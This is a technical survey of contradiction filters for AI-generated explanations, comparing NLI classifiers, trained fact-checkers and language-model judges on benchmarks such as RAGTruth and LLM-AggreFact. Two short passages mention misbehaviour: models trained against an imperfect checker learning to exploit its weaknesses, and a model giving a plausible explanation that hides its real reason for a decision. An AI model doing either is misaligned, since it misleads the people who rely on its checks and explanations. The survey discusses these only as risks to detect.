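The default action, `noop`, leaves the text as it is, so the validator detects contradictions but doesn't filter them out unless the developer chooses another action. The alternatives are `filter` (remove the failing text), `fix` (substitute a corrected value), `reask` (ask the language model again), `fix_reask` (try a fix, then ask again), `refrain` (return nothing) and `exception` (stop with an error). A developer can also supply a function, such as one that rewrites only the contradicted statements.

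Single sentences are a better unit for deletion than the default five-sentence chunks. Each chunk gets one verdict, so removing it could discard four good sentences along with a bad one. Two chunks of that size may also exceed the default limit of 256 tokens, in which case the model doesn't process the end.

The validator checks whether the sources support a statement. In its documentation, the sources are three sentences about the sun, and the statement "Pluto is the farthest planet from the sun" fails. According to a comment in the code, the statement isn't "false" but has no support in the sources. A contradiction filter would let it pass. To remove only contradictions, a user would have to change the scoring, because adjusting the minimum confidence doesn't distinguish a contradiction from an unsupported addition.

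### Training on filtered or corrected text

All of these actions delay the reply. A developer can instead run the checks in advance and train the language model on the results. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* with FENCE, an evaluator that labels each claim as supported, contradictory or unverified and writes a short justification. FENCE is a fine-tuned language model, not an NLI classifier, but its three labels are much the same as those used in NLI.

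The model being trained wrote several responses to each prompt, and FENCE checked their claims against search results and other sources. If a claim failed, the researchers asked the model whether it was true, without showing it any sources. An answer of "unknown" suggested that the fact was too obscure for the model to have learned properly. They had these claims removed because of earlier evidence that training a model to state facts it barely knows teaches it to guess. They had the other failed claims corrected. FENCE then scored the original and revised responses, and the model learned to prefer the ones with the highest share of true claims.

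On biographies, this raised the share of Llama3-8B's claims that were true from 51.0% to 65.4%. Errors fell from 17.2 to 10.8 per response and true facts rose from 17.8 to 20.4, so the improvement did not come only from making fewer claims. The model also refused more often when asked about obscure people. Correcting every false claim, including the obscure ones, gave 64.4%, so choosing between correction and removal added only about one point.

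The tests used no retrieved passages, and a model trained this way will still contradict a passage sometimes. Further rounds of revision kept making the preferred responses more accurate, but the trained model stopped improving after the third round. Any error the evaluator misses stays in the text the model learns to prefer, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained against an imperfect checker may learn to exploit its weaknesses. A developer who trains on filtered explanations should expect the same filter to find fewer errors afterwards, partly because fewer remain and partly because those are harder for it to detect.

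## Errors that remain when the right passage is found

A filter can give the wrong result even when its candidate evidence includes the right source sentence. The largest group of remaining errors consists of unsupported additions, which a contradiction filter lets through by design, not because the NLI model misclassifies them.

### Unsupported additions

The best data for estimating the size of this group come from RAGTruth, the dataset behind several of the experiments above. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had six language models write 17,790 answers, news summaries and descriptions of businesses from supplied material. Annotators marked 14,289 faulty stretches of text, or spans, and sorted them into four types:

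| Type | Source | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | A business record has "false" for reservations | The restaurant takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | A law bars "disparaging" trademarks | The law bars "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | The restaurant offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A review praises the happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

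A contradiction filter can catch only errors that conflict with the passage. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) counts the faulty characters by error type in two of the three tasks. Conflicts make up 2,349 of 31,335 faulty characters in answers to questions (7.5%) and 6,151 of 17,991 in summaries (34%). Even a perfect contradiction filter would leave more than nine-tenths of the faulty text in the answers and about two-thirds in the summaries.

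Counting characters probably understates the share of conflicts, since a wrong number is shorter than an invented sentence. But Niu and colleagues also found baseless information far more common than conflicts when they counted spans, especially in question answering. The language models they tested date from 2023, and newer ones may produce a different mix of errors.

Some of these additions are worth keeping. Annotators marked 13.5% of all spans as possibly true but not mentioned in the source. For question answering, the share calculated from the counts is 29%.

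Conflicts with the passage are surprisingly hard for an NLI model to detect. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (Kaman, 2026) ran a DeBERTa model trained on MNLI over 1,350 RAGTruth answers and scored pairs of grammatically linked words. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty pair gets a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scoring by lack of entailment gave an AUROC of 0.806 on subtle baseless information but only 0.666 on evident conflicts.

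Kaman also converted the NLI probabilities into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1 and reflect entailment, contradiction and neutral respectively. The disbelief column below is calculated from the other two averages:

| Generated text | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Contradicted by the source | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Invented | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

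On average, the NLI model's contradiction scores were no higher for contradicted text than for invented text. This is partly because Kaman compared whole sentences with chunks of up to 300 words and kept the chunk with the highest entailment minus contradiction, which tends to hide a conflict. Comparing single claims with shorter evidence might work better. Still, the model's contradiction label may not pick out the same errors that people call conflicts.

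The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection* works very differently but had the same weakness. It looks for input text that supports each part of the output, and it found 75.8% of evident baseless text but only 15.8% of evident conflicts. A conflict often copies most of the source's wording and changes one detail, so it can look well supported.

### Conclusions and causes that span several sentences

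A contradiction can depend on two source sentences that are each neutral on their own, as in the earlier example where the Alder Bridge is on Mill Lane and Mill Lane is closed to lorries. Joining the sentences helps only if both are on the shortlist and the NLI model can combine their information. Ranking by NLI score tends to leave such sentences off the shortlist.

*TV-TREES* (Sanders, Weir and Van Durme, 2024) answers questions about television clips by working backwards from the conclusion. When no single piece of evidence entails a statement, a language model splits the statement into two simpler ones that together amount to it, and the system looks for evidence for each, splitting again if necessary. This method suits checking whether evidence supports a statement. A failed search shows only that support is missing, so a contradiction filter would have to search for a proof of the opposite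 statement, here that lorries can't use the bridge.

Filters can also miss unsupported causal claims. A source might report that a ring road opened in 1974 and that a bridge closed to lorries the same year, while the generated explanation says, "The bridge closed to lorries because the ring road had opened." If a splitter separates the two clauses, the source entails each one, and the causal link goes unchecked. When the sentence is kept whole, a support check may reject it, but a contradiction filter should still pass it, since nothing in the source denies the link. Even a source that attributes the closure to a weak deck may not contradict the sentence, because a closure can have two causes.

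RAGTruth includes a similar case without a causal word. The source mentions that a couple divorced in 1968 and that the woman was at a premiere in 2006. The generated text connects these facts by adding that the couple "later reconciled" and attended together.

Such errors are easy to overlook. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) revised RAGTruth's annotations and added 3,540 spans that the original annotators had not marked. Of these, 39% were unsupported generalisations and 18% were inferences stated as fact. Invented causes would belong to the second group, but the paper does not count them separately.

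### Negation, numbers and units

Sanders and colleagues found that their small NLI model, trained on SNLI and MNLI, "tends to ignore negation". They added GPT-3.5 as a further check but reported no error rate. In a contradiction filter, this weakness would let "Lorries may use the bridge" through even when the source sentence forbids it.

A language model can also turn missing information into a negative claim. Some of RAGTruth's business records have empty fields, and the models often treated these as "no", for instance by writing that a restaurant has no Wi-Fi when the record leaves the field blank. Such claims account for 1,642 spans, or 17.7% of the errors in the business descriptions. The annotators classed them as baseless information, since an empty field doesn't mean "no". A contradiction filter will therefore probably let them through, even though they may mislead a customer as much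 as a contradiction would.

Numerical errors can go undetected when every number in the statement also appears in the source. One RAGTruth passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and gives weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. The generated answer gives weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. A check that only looks for each number in the passage would find no error. To detect the conflict, the NLI model must match each range to its purpose.

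People miss these errors too. *Retromorphic Testing* added 3,540 spans to RAGTruth's original labels, and 900 of them (25%) were numerical or logical inconsistencies. In one, the source describes an illness that affected 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew, but the generated text gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Many of the 900 contradict the source, which suggests that the original labels undercount the errors a contradiction filter could catch.

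Different units can cause a false contradiction. If the source gives a bridge's height limit as 4.2 metres and the explanation gives 13 feet 9 inches, the two agree, but an NLI model may label them contradictory because the numbers differ. Ordinary software can convert both to the same unit before the comparison, which is more reliable than depending on the model to have learned the conversion.

### Implied meaning and specialist vocabulary

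Readers infer much of a text's meaning from more than its literal wording. In one RAGTruth case, a reviewer complains that finding a table was a hassle because the restaurant is always crowded, and the generated text describes the restaurant as "in a crowded area". Both use the word "crowded", but a restaurant can be crowded even if the area around it is not.

Dialogue relies heavily on implied meaning. Sanders and colleagues judged existing NLI models poorly suited to it, so they had GPT-3.5 write five plain inferences from each piece of dialogue and ran the NLI model on those. A developer could do the same with interviews or transcripts. The inferences can be wrong, though, so the researchers needed another check to confirm that the inferences matched the dialogue.

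The user's question can also change which differences matter. Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference*, give the pair "Jack is working in the park" and "Jack is sleeping in the park". The sentences contradict each other but give the same answer to "Where is Jack?" None of the prompting methods they tried exceeded 83% on any of four datasets built around such questions. Some of the shortfall probably comes from wrong labels, since their spot checks found that only 76% to 94% of the labels were correct.

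For specialist vocabulary, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, provide figures from legal documents. They had a language model write 50 documents for a fictional aerospace company and plant contradictions in them, then tested bart-large-mnli on pairs of sentences. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Sentence pairs | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall |
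|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one document | 83 | 31 | 37% | 82% |
| Across two documents | 212 | 34 | 16% | 67% |

Besides the vocabulary, differences in subject matter could also explain the low precision. Giri and colleagues reported that the same model gave very high contradiction scores to unrelated text, and some of the legal pairs concern different procedures. The recall estimate is probably too high, because the test contained only the planted contradictions and pairs that at least one detector had picked out. Reviewers who read the documents noticed a contradiction in only 43% of cases, so the task is hard for people as well.

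Checkers can miss even blunt contradictions in legal text. A detector that combined the NLI model with GPT-4o missed a contradiction between two sentences about joint projects. One sentence requires all joint projects started after a certain date to follow a framework, and the other makes the same projects "exempt from adhering to this framework".

### Shortcuts learned from training data

Several of these failures fit a pattern that researchers found in 2018 and 2019, in which the wording of a hypothesis often reveals its label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI pairs and 53% of MNLI pairs, compared with about a third for guessing. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording, such as "nobody"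 and "never", which were common in contradictions. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports similar clues in other datasets.

If a filter's NLI model relies on clues in a statement's wording, the filter may flag "Lorries can never use the Alder Bridge" because of "never", even if the source supports it. A developer can test for this by pairing correct statements with an empty premise, since any high contradiction score must then come from the statement's wording.

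*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) showed that models trained on MNLI often treated word overlap as entailment. They tended to judge that "The doctor paid the actor" followed from "The doctor was paid by the actor". A filter that uses such a model can miss errors that swap two roles, such as an explanation in which the builder sued the council when, in the passage, the council sued the builder.

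Large language models now seem to mostly avoid the overlap shortcut. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, tried 13 recent models as NLI judges and chose Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. They then gave it contradictory pairs with an extra sentence that reused words from both texts but did not resolve the contradiction. Gemma wrongly treated the contradiction as resolved for 2% of the sentences written by another language model and 6% of those written by hand.

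That result doesn't show that the small classifiers used in many filters avoid these shortcuts. The tests by Kaman and by Mantravadi and colleagues are recent, but both used models trained on MNLI, the dataset in which the earlier researchers found these clues. Neither test isolates the effect of the shortcuts, so the shortcuts are only a plausible cause of the poor results.

### When readers disagree about the label

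Some wrong verdicts are wrong only for some readers. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI, in a dataset called ChaosNLI. They deliberately chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Four of the results show how much readers can differ:

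| Premise (shortened) | Hypothesis (shortened) | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. | She is listening to music. | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Adrin's hands cock a pair of pistols. | Adrin is preparing to fire. | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| A person glides with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety. | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Men at a bar see a blonde woman with a "fabulous" figure. | The men didn't appreciate her figure. | 0 | 44 | 56 |

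The majority label from 100 new readers differed from the original label for 25% of the relabeled SNLI pairs and 32% of the relabeled MNLI pairs. The pairs with a different majority label make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, so a model that always matched the new majority would score at most about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MNLI against the published labels.

The limit is lower on the contested pairs alone. Nie and colleagues recruited a second group of 100 raters for samples of 200 pairs, and its majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. Individual readers agree less often. Chan and colleagues found 275 MNLI pairs for which contradiction was the most common label, but on average only 62% of raters had chosen it, and raters were not unanimous on any of the pairs.

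Current models are close to perfect where readers agree. These figures for Gemma-4-31B on the contested MNLI pairs are calculated from the accuracies that Chan and colleagues give at several levels of agreement:

| Raters who chose the most common label | Pairs | Gemma's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 57 | 100% |
| 80% to 90% | 232 | 93% |
| 70% to 80% | 291 | 88% |
| Below 70% | 1,019 | 66% |

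Gemma's overall accuracy was 75%. In 2020, the best model in the study by Nie and colleagues reached 64% on the same pairs. Gemma's score is about halfway between that result and a rough ceiling of 86%.

Readers disagree about whether some statements contradict a passage, so a filter's precision and recall measured against one person's labels can't reach 100%, and tuning it to gain the last few points may only fit it to that person's judgment. Labels from several people for each test statement would show which errors are clear. A developer could also decide what share of readers must see a contradiction before the filter acts, but an NLI score is a poor guide to that share. On the MNLI pairs, none of the nine models tested in 2020 predicted the distribution of raters' labels better than a rule that gives each label a probability of one third.

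### Contradictions that more context would resolve

Readers often disagree about whether two statements contradict each other because some can imagine how both might be true. Chan and colleagues begin with the example of a woman who hates coffee and buys it every day. Both can be true if her job includes fetching coffee for her coworkers.

A filter can mistake a correct exception to a rule for a contradiction. If the passage states that the Alder Bridge closed to lorries in 1974, the filter will probably flag "The council's gritting lorries still cross it in winter under a special permit", even if that sentence is true.

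Chan and colleagues tested how often added context can resolve a contradiction, using the 195 of their 275 pairs that Gemma also labelled as contradictions. They asked language models to write one sentence that didn't contradict the premise and that, when added to it, made the hypothesis follow. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded most often, on 63% of the pairs as judged by Gemma. This figure is approximate because Gemma matched the human verdict on 82% of the examples where two human annotators agreed, but it suggests that many contested contradictions depend on information the text leaves out.

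One remedy is to include the rest of the explanation in the NLI model's premise, but a language model could then get a real contradiction past the filter by inventing a reason for it. Models invent such reasons without being prompted to. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) examined answers to questions on which the supplied sources disagreed. In about 13% of the faulty answers, the model had made up information to reconcile the sources.

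A qualification such as "under a special permit" should count only if the source supports it. The filter can check for that support and add the qualification to the premise only if the check passes. If the source never mentions permits, the filter can't distinguish a correct exception from a false one, so a person has to decide.

### Outdated and conflicting sources

Even when the model correctly detects a contradiction, the filter can remove a true statement because the retrieved passage is wrong. False sources seem to be less common than conflicting ones, at least in search results. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) covers 458 queries with about nine results each. Annotators found conflicts between the sources for 297 of the queries (65%), but only five cases of misinformation. Some of the queries come from collections built around disputed or changing facts, so 65% is probably well above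 the rate for ordinary questions.

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) breaks down the same queries. In 62, some of the sources were out of date. In another 115, the answers differed but could all be correct, as when a rule varies by country. In both cases, a contradiction filter can flag a true statement because one passage conflicts with it, even if another supports it.

A diagram in *EG-RAG* (Hong, Moon and colleagues, 2026) labels two retrieved sentences about Pluto as contradictory, although both are true. One reports that astronomers reclassified it as a dwarf planet in 2006, and the other that it "had long been known as the ninth planet". A filter that acts on the highest contradiction score could delete the correct statement about 2006 because of the older description. Subtracting that score from the highest entailment score would probably keep the statement in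 this example.

One system compares the retrieved sentences before the language model writes, then gives the model the groups that agree and disagree. A developer could use the same comparison to flag conflicting passages for the filter. If two passages conflict and both have dates, the filter should not remove a statement just because the older one contradicts it. This rule fails when a new page repeats old information. When several answers can all be correct, the explanation should give each one with the conditions under which it holds. Models often fail to do this. In *Consensus or Conflict?*, 42% of the faulty responses gave only one of the conflicting answers.

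Some evidence suggests that removing conflicting material can lower accuracy. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports that Self-RAG, a method in which a language model critiques its own retrieval and output, scored 47.8% on questions with conflicting sources, compared with 49.2% for ordinary retrieval. The paper attributes the lower score to a filter that removed too much contradictory evidence. The 1.4-point difference is below the two-point threshold the paper uses elsewhere, so it could be noise.

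### Agreement with the source and the model's reasoning

Even an explanation that agrees with a correct source may not describe how the language model reached its answer. Suppose a model advises a council to refuse a haulage firm's request to use a bridge, and its explanation cites the bridge's weight limit. The retrieved passage confirms the limit, so the filter accepts the explanation. But the model may have advised refusal because the firm's name resembles that of a company with a bad record in its training data. The filter can't detect this because it only compares the explanation with the passage and has no access to the computation that produced the advice.

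A model can easily write a fitting explanation for a conclusion it did not reach. Chan and colleagues gave models both a premise and a conclusion, so the models only had to connect them. Depending on the model, 66% to 91% of the resulting sentences were consistent with the premise.

Testing whether an explanation gives the model's real reason requires changing the input. The council could submit the same request with a lorry well under the weight limit. If the model still advises refusal, the weight limit did not decide the first answer, or at least not on its own.

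## Comparison with trained fact-checkers and language-model judges

The filter described so far uses a general NLI model, trained mostly on pairs of short sentences. A developer can replace that model with a small one trained to check claims against documents, or with a language-model judge, which is a general language model asked whether the passage and the statement agree. Both usually beat general NLI models in published tests, but nearly all of those tests measure whether a passage supports a statement, not whether it contradicts it.

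### How MiniCheck made its training data

Training on sentence pairs gives an NLI model little practice at combining evidence from different places. *MiniCheck* illustrates the problem with a radio interview about airlines. One speaker expects the airlines to say that weather and labour problems are out of their control. The other accepts the excuse for weather but not for labour. The generated summary says that experts disagree with the airlines about both. To find the error, a checker has to check the claim about weather separately, using both the reply and the remark it answers.

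The MiniCheck researchers had language models write training examples that require this skill. Their main method starts from a claim:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusion. This document supports the claim.
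4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. If the fact no longer follows, the new document doesn't support the claim.

The claim that lorries can't use the Alder Bridge might rest on two sentences, one saying that the bridge is on Mill Lane and the other that Mill Lane is closed to lorries. A document without the second sentence doesn't support the claim, but it still describes the bridge in much the same words. A model that relies on word overlap will get many of these examples wrong, so training pushes it to check every fact and combine information across sentences. A companion method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, and the researchers then delete the document's sentences one at a time and recheck which of the summary's facts still follow.

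The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 difficult pairs from ANLI and trained Flan-T5 (770 million parameters) on the combined data. On their benchmark, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. The same base model trained on all 163,000 ANLI pairs scored only 61.4%, so the training data must account for the 13-point gap. Other checkers built on NLI models, including both SummaC methods, scored between 61% and 68%.

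*ThinknCheck* (2026), which describes a billion-parameter checker that reasons before it decides, still lists multi-step cases as a weakness of MiniCheck. The bigger drawback for a contradiction filter is that MiniCheck only checks for support. It has just two labels because the researchers merged contradictions, which were rare in the test data, with neutral cases as "unsupported".

### LLM-AggreFact in 2026

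Those scores come from the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. It originally combined ten datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim, and LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the later addition of RAGTruth. The overall score is the unweighted average of balanced accuracy across the eleven datasets, so RAGTruth counts for only one-eleventh of the score even though it supplies 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims.

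The table below covers all eleven datasets. The upper rows come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), which recorded the top of the leaderboard on 15 November 2026. The rows from Qwen3-32B down come from *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025).

| System | Kind | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | not published | 79.5% |
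| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | Decision model | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| nimble-v4 | Decision model | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted language model | 32 billion | 77.6% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Trained checker | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted language model | not published | 75.9% |
| HalluGuard | Trained checker | 4 billion | 75.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted language model | 8 billion | 70.3% |
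| Llama-3.2-1B | Prompted language model | 1 billion | 50.3% |

Decision models, which appeared in 2026, answer a user's question with a probability instead of text. In principle, a developer could ask one directly whether a passage contradicts a statement, but the benchmark doesn't test this use.

Scores have risen slowly. On the original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, only three points above GPT-4's result in 2024. On ExpertQA, a set of questions and answers from specialists, GPT-4 scored 59.2% and nimble-v4-max 60.4%.

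Faulty labels are probably part of the reason. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that judged 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and another benchmark, HoVer, to be ambiguous and 6.6% to be mislabelled. MiniCheck-7B has a macro F1 of 72.9% on a cleaned version of ExpertQA, against a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on the original. The two measures differ, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Small gaps near the top of the leaderboard therefore mean little, especially as the 95% interval for GauntletScore alone runs from 78.5% to 80.5%.

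### FaithLens and HalluGuard

Some newer checkers write an explanation with each verdict, which could help a system that rewrites flagged statements. FaithLens is a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Si and colleagues took 52,000 public training examples, including some made by MiniCheck's methods, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the reasoning and an explanation for each. They kept 28,000, discarding those with a wrong verdict, an unhelpful explanation or little value for other kinds of example. In a further round of training, the model earned one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led an untrained copy of Llama to the right answer. (That reward doesn't test whether the explanations describe how FaithLens reached its verdict.)

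FaithLens had an average macro F1 of 86.4% on the cleaned LLM-AggreFact plus HoVer, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.2, 80.7% for MiniCheck-7B and 56.3% for the Llama model it started from. The lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to rank the two. On HoVer, the most relevant part for claims that draw on several facts, FaithLens and GPT-5.2 both scored 82.9% and MiniCheck-7B scored 74.9%. These figures are not comparable with those in the leaderboard table, because the labels and the measure are different.

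HalluGuard is a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, half the size of FaithLens. To train it, Bergeron and colleagues had Llama 3.3 write 86,024 claims about web documents. Half the claims were supported by the documents, a quarter contradicted them and a quarter added unsupported information. The researchers then trained the model to prefer a large Qwen3 model's verdicts and justifications to those of a tiny one. This raised its score on the original LLM-AggreFact from 73.8% to 75.7%. Reasoning had a larger effect than this training, as HalluGuard's score fell to 67.6% when the prompt included an instruction to skip reasoning.

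Its results on RAGTruth show what a balanced accuracy of 84% can mean in use:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 984 | 282 |
| Supported claims | 1,396 | 13,649 |

HalluGuard caught 78% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 9% of the supported ones. Because only 8% of the claims were unsupported, its precision was 41%. Better checkers still have the base-rate problem that makes thresholds hard to set for NLI models.

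Both systems give only two verdicts, although HalluGuard's training claims originally had three types. Retraining it to separate contradictions from unsupported additions should need no new claims, and Bergeron and colleagues list the distinction as future work. Until then, a developer could use an NLI model or a judge to look for contradictions among only the statements the checker rejects. This works if the checker rejects most contradicted statements, which needs to be tested separately. A support-based detector described earlier found most of the baseless text in RAGTruth but few of the conflicts.

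### Frontier models as judges

Most comparisons between judges and small checkers use language models from 2023 to 2025. In a more recent test, Hobbs and Hinson gave an unnamed frontier model 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact, with the full document for each. It scored 79.6%, and their own system scored 80.0% on the same claims, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The frontier model is about level with the best decision models and roughly two points above MiniCheck-7B, from 2024. A different prompt might have raised its score.

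A more expensive judge isn't reliably better, at least on the tests published so far. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight language models on whether cited sources supported the text. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1, 0.750, and GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest, 0.649. The much smaller GPT-5-mini came fourth with 0.710. All the confidence intervals overlapped, though a larger test might separate the models.

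Judges have a clearer advantage where the evidence is harder to assemble. In the SciFact and CliniFact study, even small language models given the same sentences as the NLI rule did far better on the clinical claims. *DeepFact* (2026) tested claims from the long reports that AI research assistants write. Its verifier was right 83.4% of the time, 24.9 percentage points more than the best traditional fact-checker. A near tie on LLM-AggreFact may therefore not hold for long, technical explanations.

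Splitting a text into parts seems to help judges with long summaries but can hurt on short claims. GauntletScore splits a claim and has more than one model check each part. On full news articles paired with summaries of several sentences, it scored 9 and 11 points higher than two of its own models did when each was asked once about the whole summary. On claims from Wikipedia, it scored 4 points lower than one of those models.

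### Prompts, biases and missing answers

An NLI model with fixed weights gives essentially the same score each time it gets the same pair. A judge's verdict can depend on the wording of the question, and a hosted judge can change when the provider updates the model. HalluGuard dropped eight points when a single instruction made it skip its reasoning, though other models may be less sensitive. Judges can also disagree widely with each other, as the three in the RAGTruth repair experiment did.

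A language-model judge may also overrate text like its own. A paper cited in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) states in its title that language-model evaluators "recognize and favor their own generations". The size of this effect is less clear for a yes-or-no check against a passage than for a comparison between two essays. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different model family than the model that wrote the explanation. Google DeepMind (2024) averaged the scores of three judges from different companies for its FACTS Grounding benchmark.

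Language-model judges sometimes return no usable verdict. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the frontier model gave no readable answer for 13 of the 2,992 claims. A classifier always returns a number, but a filter that uses a judge needs a rule for these rare cases.

### What each check costs

Two papers measured costs on their own test sets. Both priced the small models at $0.80 per hour of graphics-card time and the large ones at what the provider charged. These are the totals converted to a cost per 1,000 claims:

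| Test | Checker | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (2024) | NLI model, 770 million parameters | $0.02 |
| | MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | $0.02 |
| | GPT-4 | $8.23 |
| FaithLens (2025) | FaithLens, 8 billion parameters | $0.08 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | $1.00 |
| | GPT-5.2 | $12.75 |

The two tests use different documents, so costs can be compared only within each test. In one, GPT-4 cost over 400 times as much as MiniCheck. In the other, DeepSeek-V3.2 cost about 12 times as much as FaithLens and had a macro F1 of 84.4%, less than two points below GPT-5.2, so a strong checker no longer has to be very expensive.

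Costs grow with the number of comparisons. *MiniCheck* uses the example of biographies that are 110 to 150 words long and contain 26 to 41 facts. Checking each fact in one biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. At the prices in the FaithLens test, those comparisons would cost about $1.70 to $2.60 with GPT-5.2 and one or two cents with FaithLens. A language-model judge can avoid much of this cost by reading all five documents, or judging several facts, in one call.

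Privacy can also determine which checker to use. An NLI model or a small trained checker runs on the developer's own hardware, so confidential passages never leave it. Open language models can also run locally, but the useful ones need more memory. Very small ones make poor judges without special training. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 50.3%, when guessing would give 50%.

### Where NLI held its own

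*An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (Rashno and Zulkernine, 2026) describes a system that identifies the emotions of people in short video clips and cites evidence for each claim. Rashno and Zulkernine compared a DeBERTa NLI model with a prompted multimodal language model for checking whether the evidence supports the claim. On 56 pairs labelled by people, each model agreed with the labels 84% of the time. They kept the NLI model because it avoided a call to the larger model.

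With 56 pairs, an observed 84% is compatible with a true rate of about 72% to 91%, so one method could be clearly better without this test detecting it. The claims also differ from those in most explanations. Still, the result shows that a developer shouldn't assume a judge is better before trying both on a sample of real statements.

*HalluScan* also found that NLI outperformed a judge, but the comparison is weak. It covers 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The NLI model had an AUROC of 0.584 and the judge 0.510, where guessing gives 0.5. The judge appears to have been a similarly small model, and its scores ranked answers slightly worse than chance until the benchmark reversed them. Many of the questions also tested general knowledge without a supplied passage, so an answer could be wrong without contradicting any source. The best method, with an AUROC of 0.688,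 had the model rate its own claims, which required five extra runs.

The strongest reason to keep an NLI model in a contradiction filter is its separate contradiction label. A developer can also ask a language-model judge for three labels, and a good judge may assign them more accurately than the NLI model, since the judge in Sinha's tests raised few false alarms. But little published evidence shows how well current judges separate contradictions from unsupported additions, because the main benchmarks combine the two.

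### Screening with NLI before a judge

A filter can run the NLI model on every sentence and send only those with a high contradiction score to a language-model judge. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, of which the source contradicts 50, the NLI model correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 91 others, so the judge checks 136 sentences instead of 1,000. Suppose the judge confirms 95% of the real contradictions and clears 80% of the false ones. The filter then ends up with about 43 true flags and 18 false ones, which raises precision from 33% to 70%.

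中島, 田宮 and 柿崎 (2026), in *意味的類似度とNLIによる候補絞り込みを用いたRAGデータベースのレコード間矛盾検知*, tested this arrangement at the Japanese company NEC and presented it at a language-processing conference in March. They looked for contradictions between records in a retrieval database rather than errors in generated text. They had GPT-4o write a contradictory version of each of 250 Japanese passages, which gave 500 records. An embedding search or a clustering method proposed similar pairs. An NLI model compared the sentences of each pair, and pairs whose highest contradiction score reached 0.7 went to GPT-4o mini for a yes-or-no verdict.

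| Source of candidate pairs | Language model alone: precision | Recall | NLI first: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| K-means clusters | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Hierarchical clusters | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Gaussian mixture clusters | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

Judging from the rounded figures, with nearest neighbours the NLI screen removed about 140 pairs that GPT-4o mini would have wrongly called contradictory and lost about 12 real contradictions. This raised precision, but more than half of the final flags were still false.

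The screen reduced the language model's workload only modestly, leaving it to process between 64.1% and 68.5% of the original tokens. At most about a fifth of the nearest-neighbour pairs were real contradictions, so a better screen could have removed far more text. NLI models tend to raise false alarms on similar passages with different details, and the search had selected for similarity. Screening every sentence of an explanation may remove a larger share, because many of those sentences plainly agree with the source.

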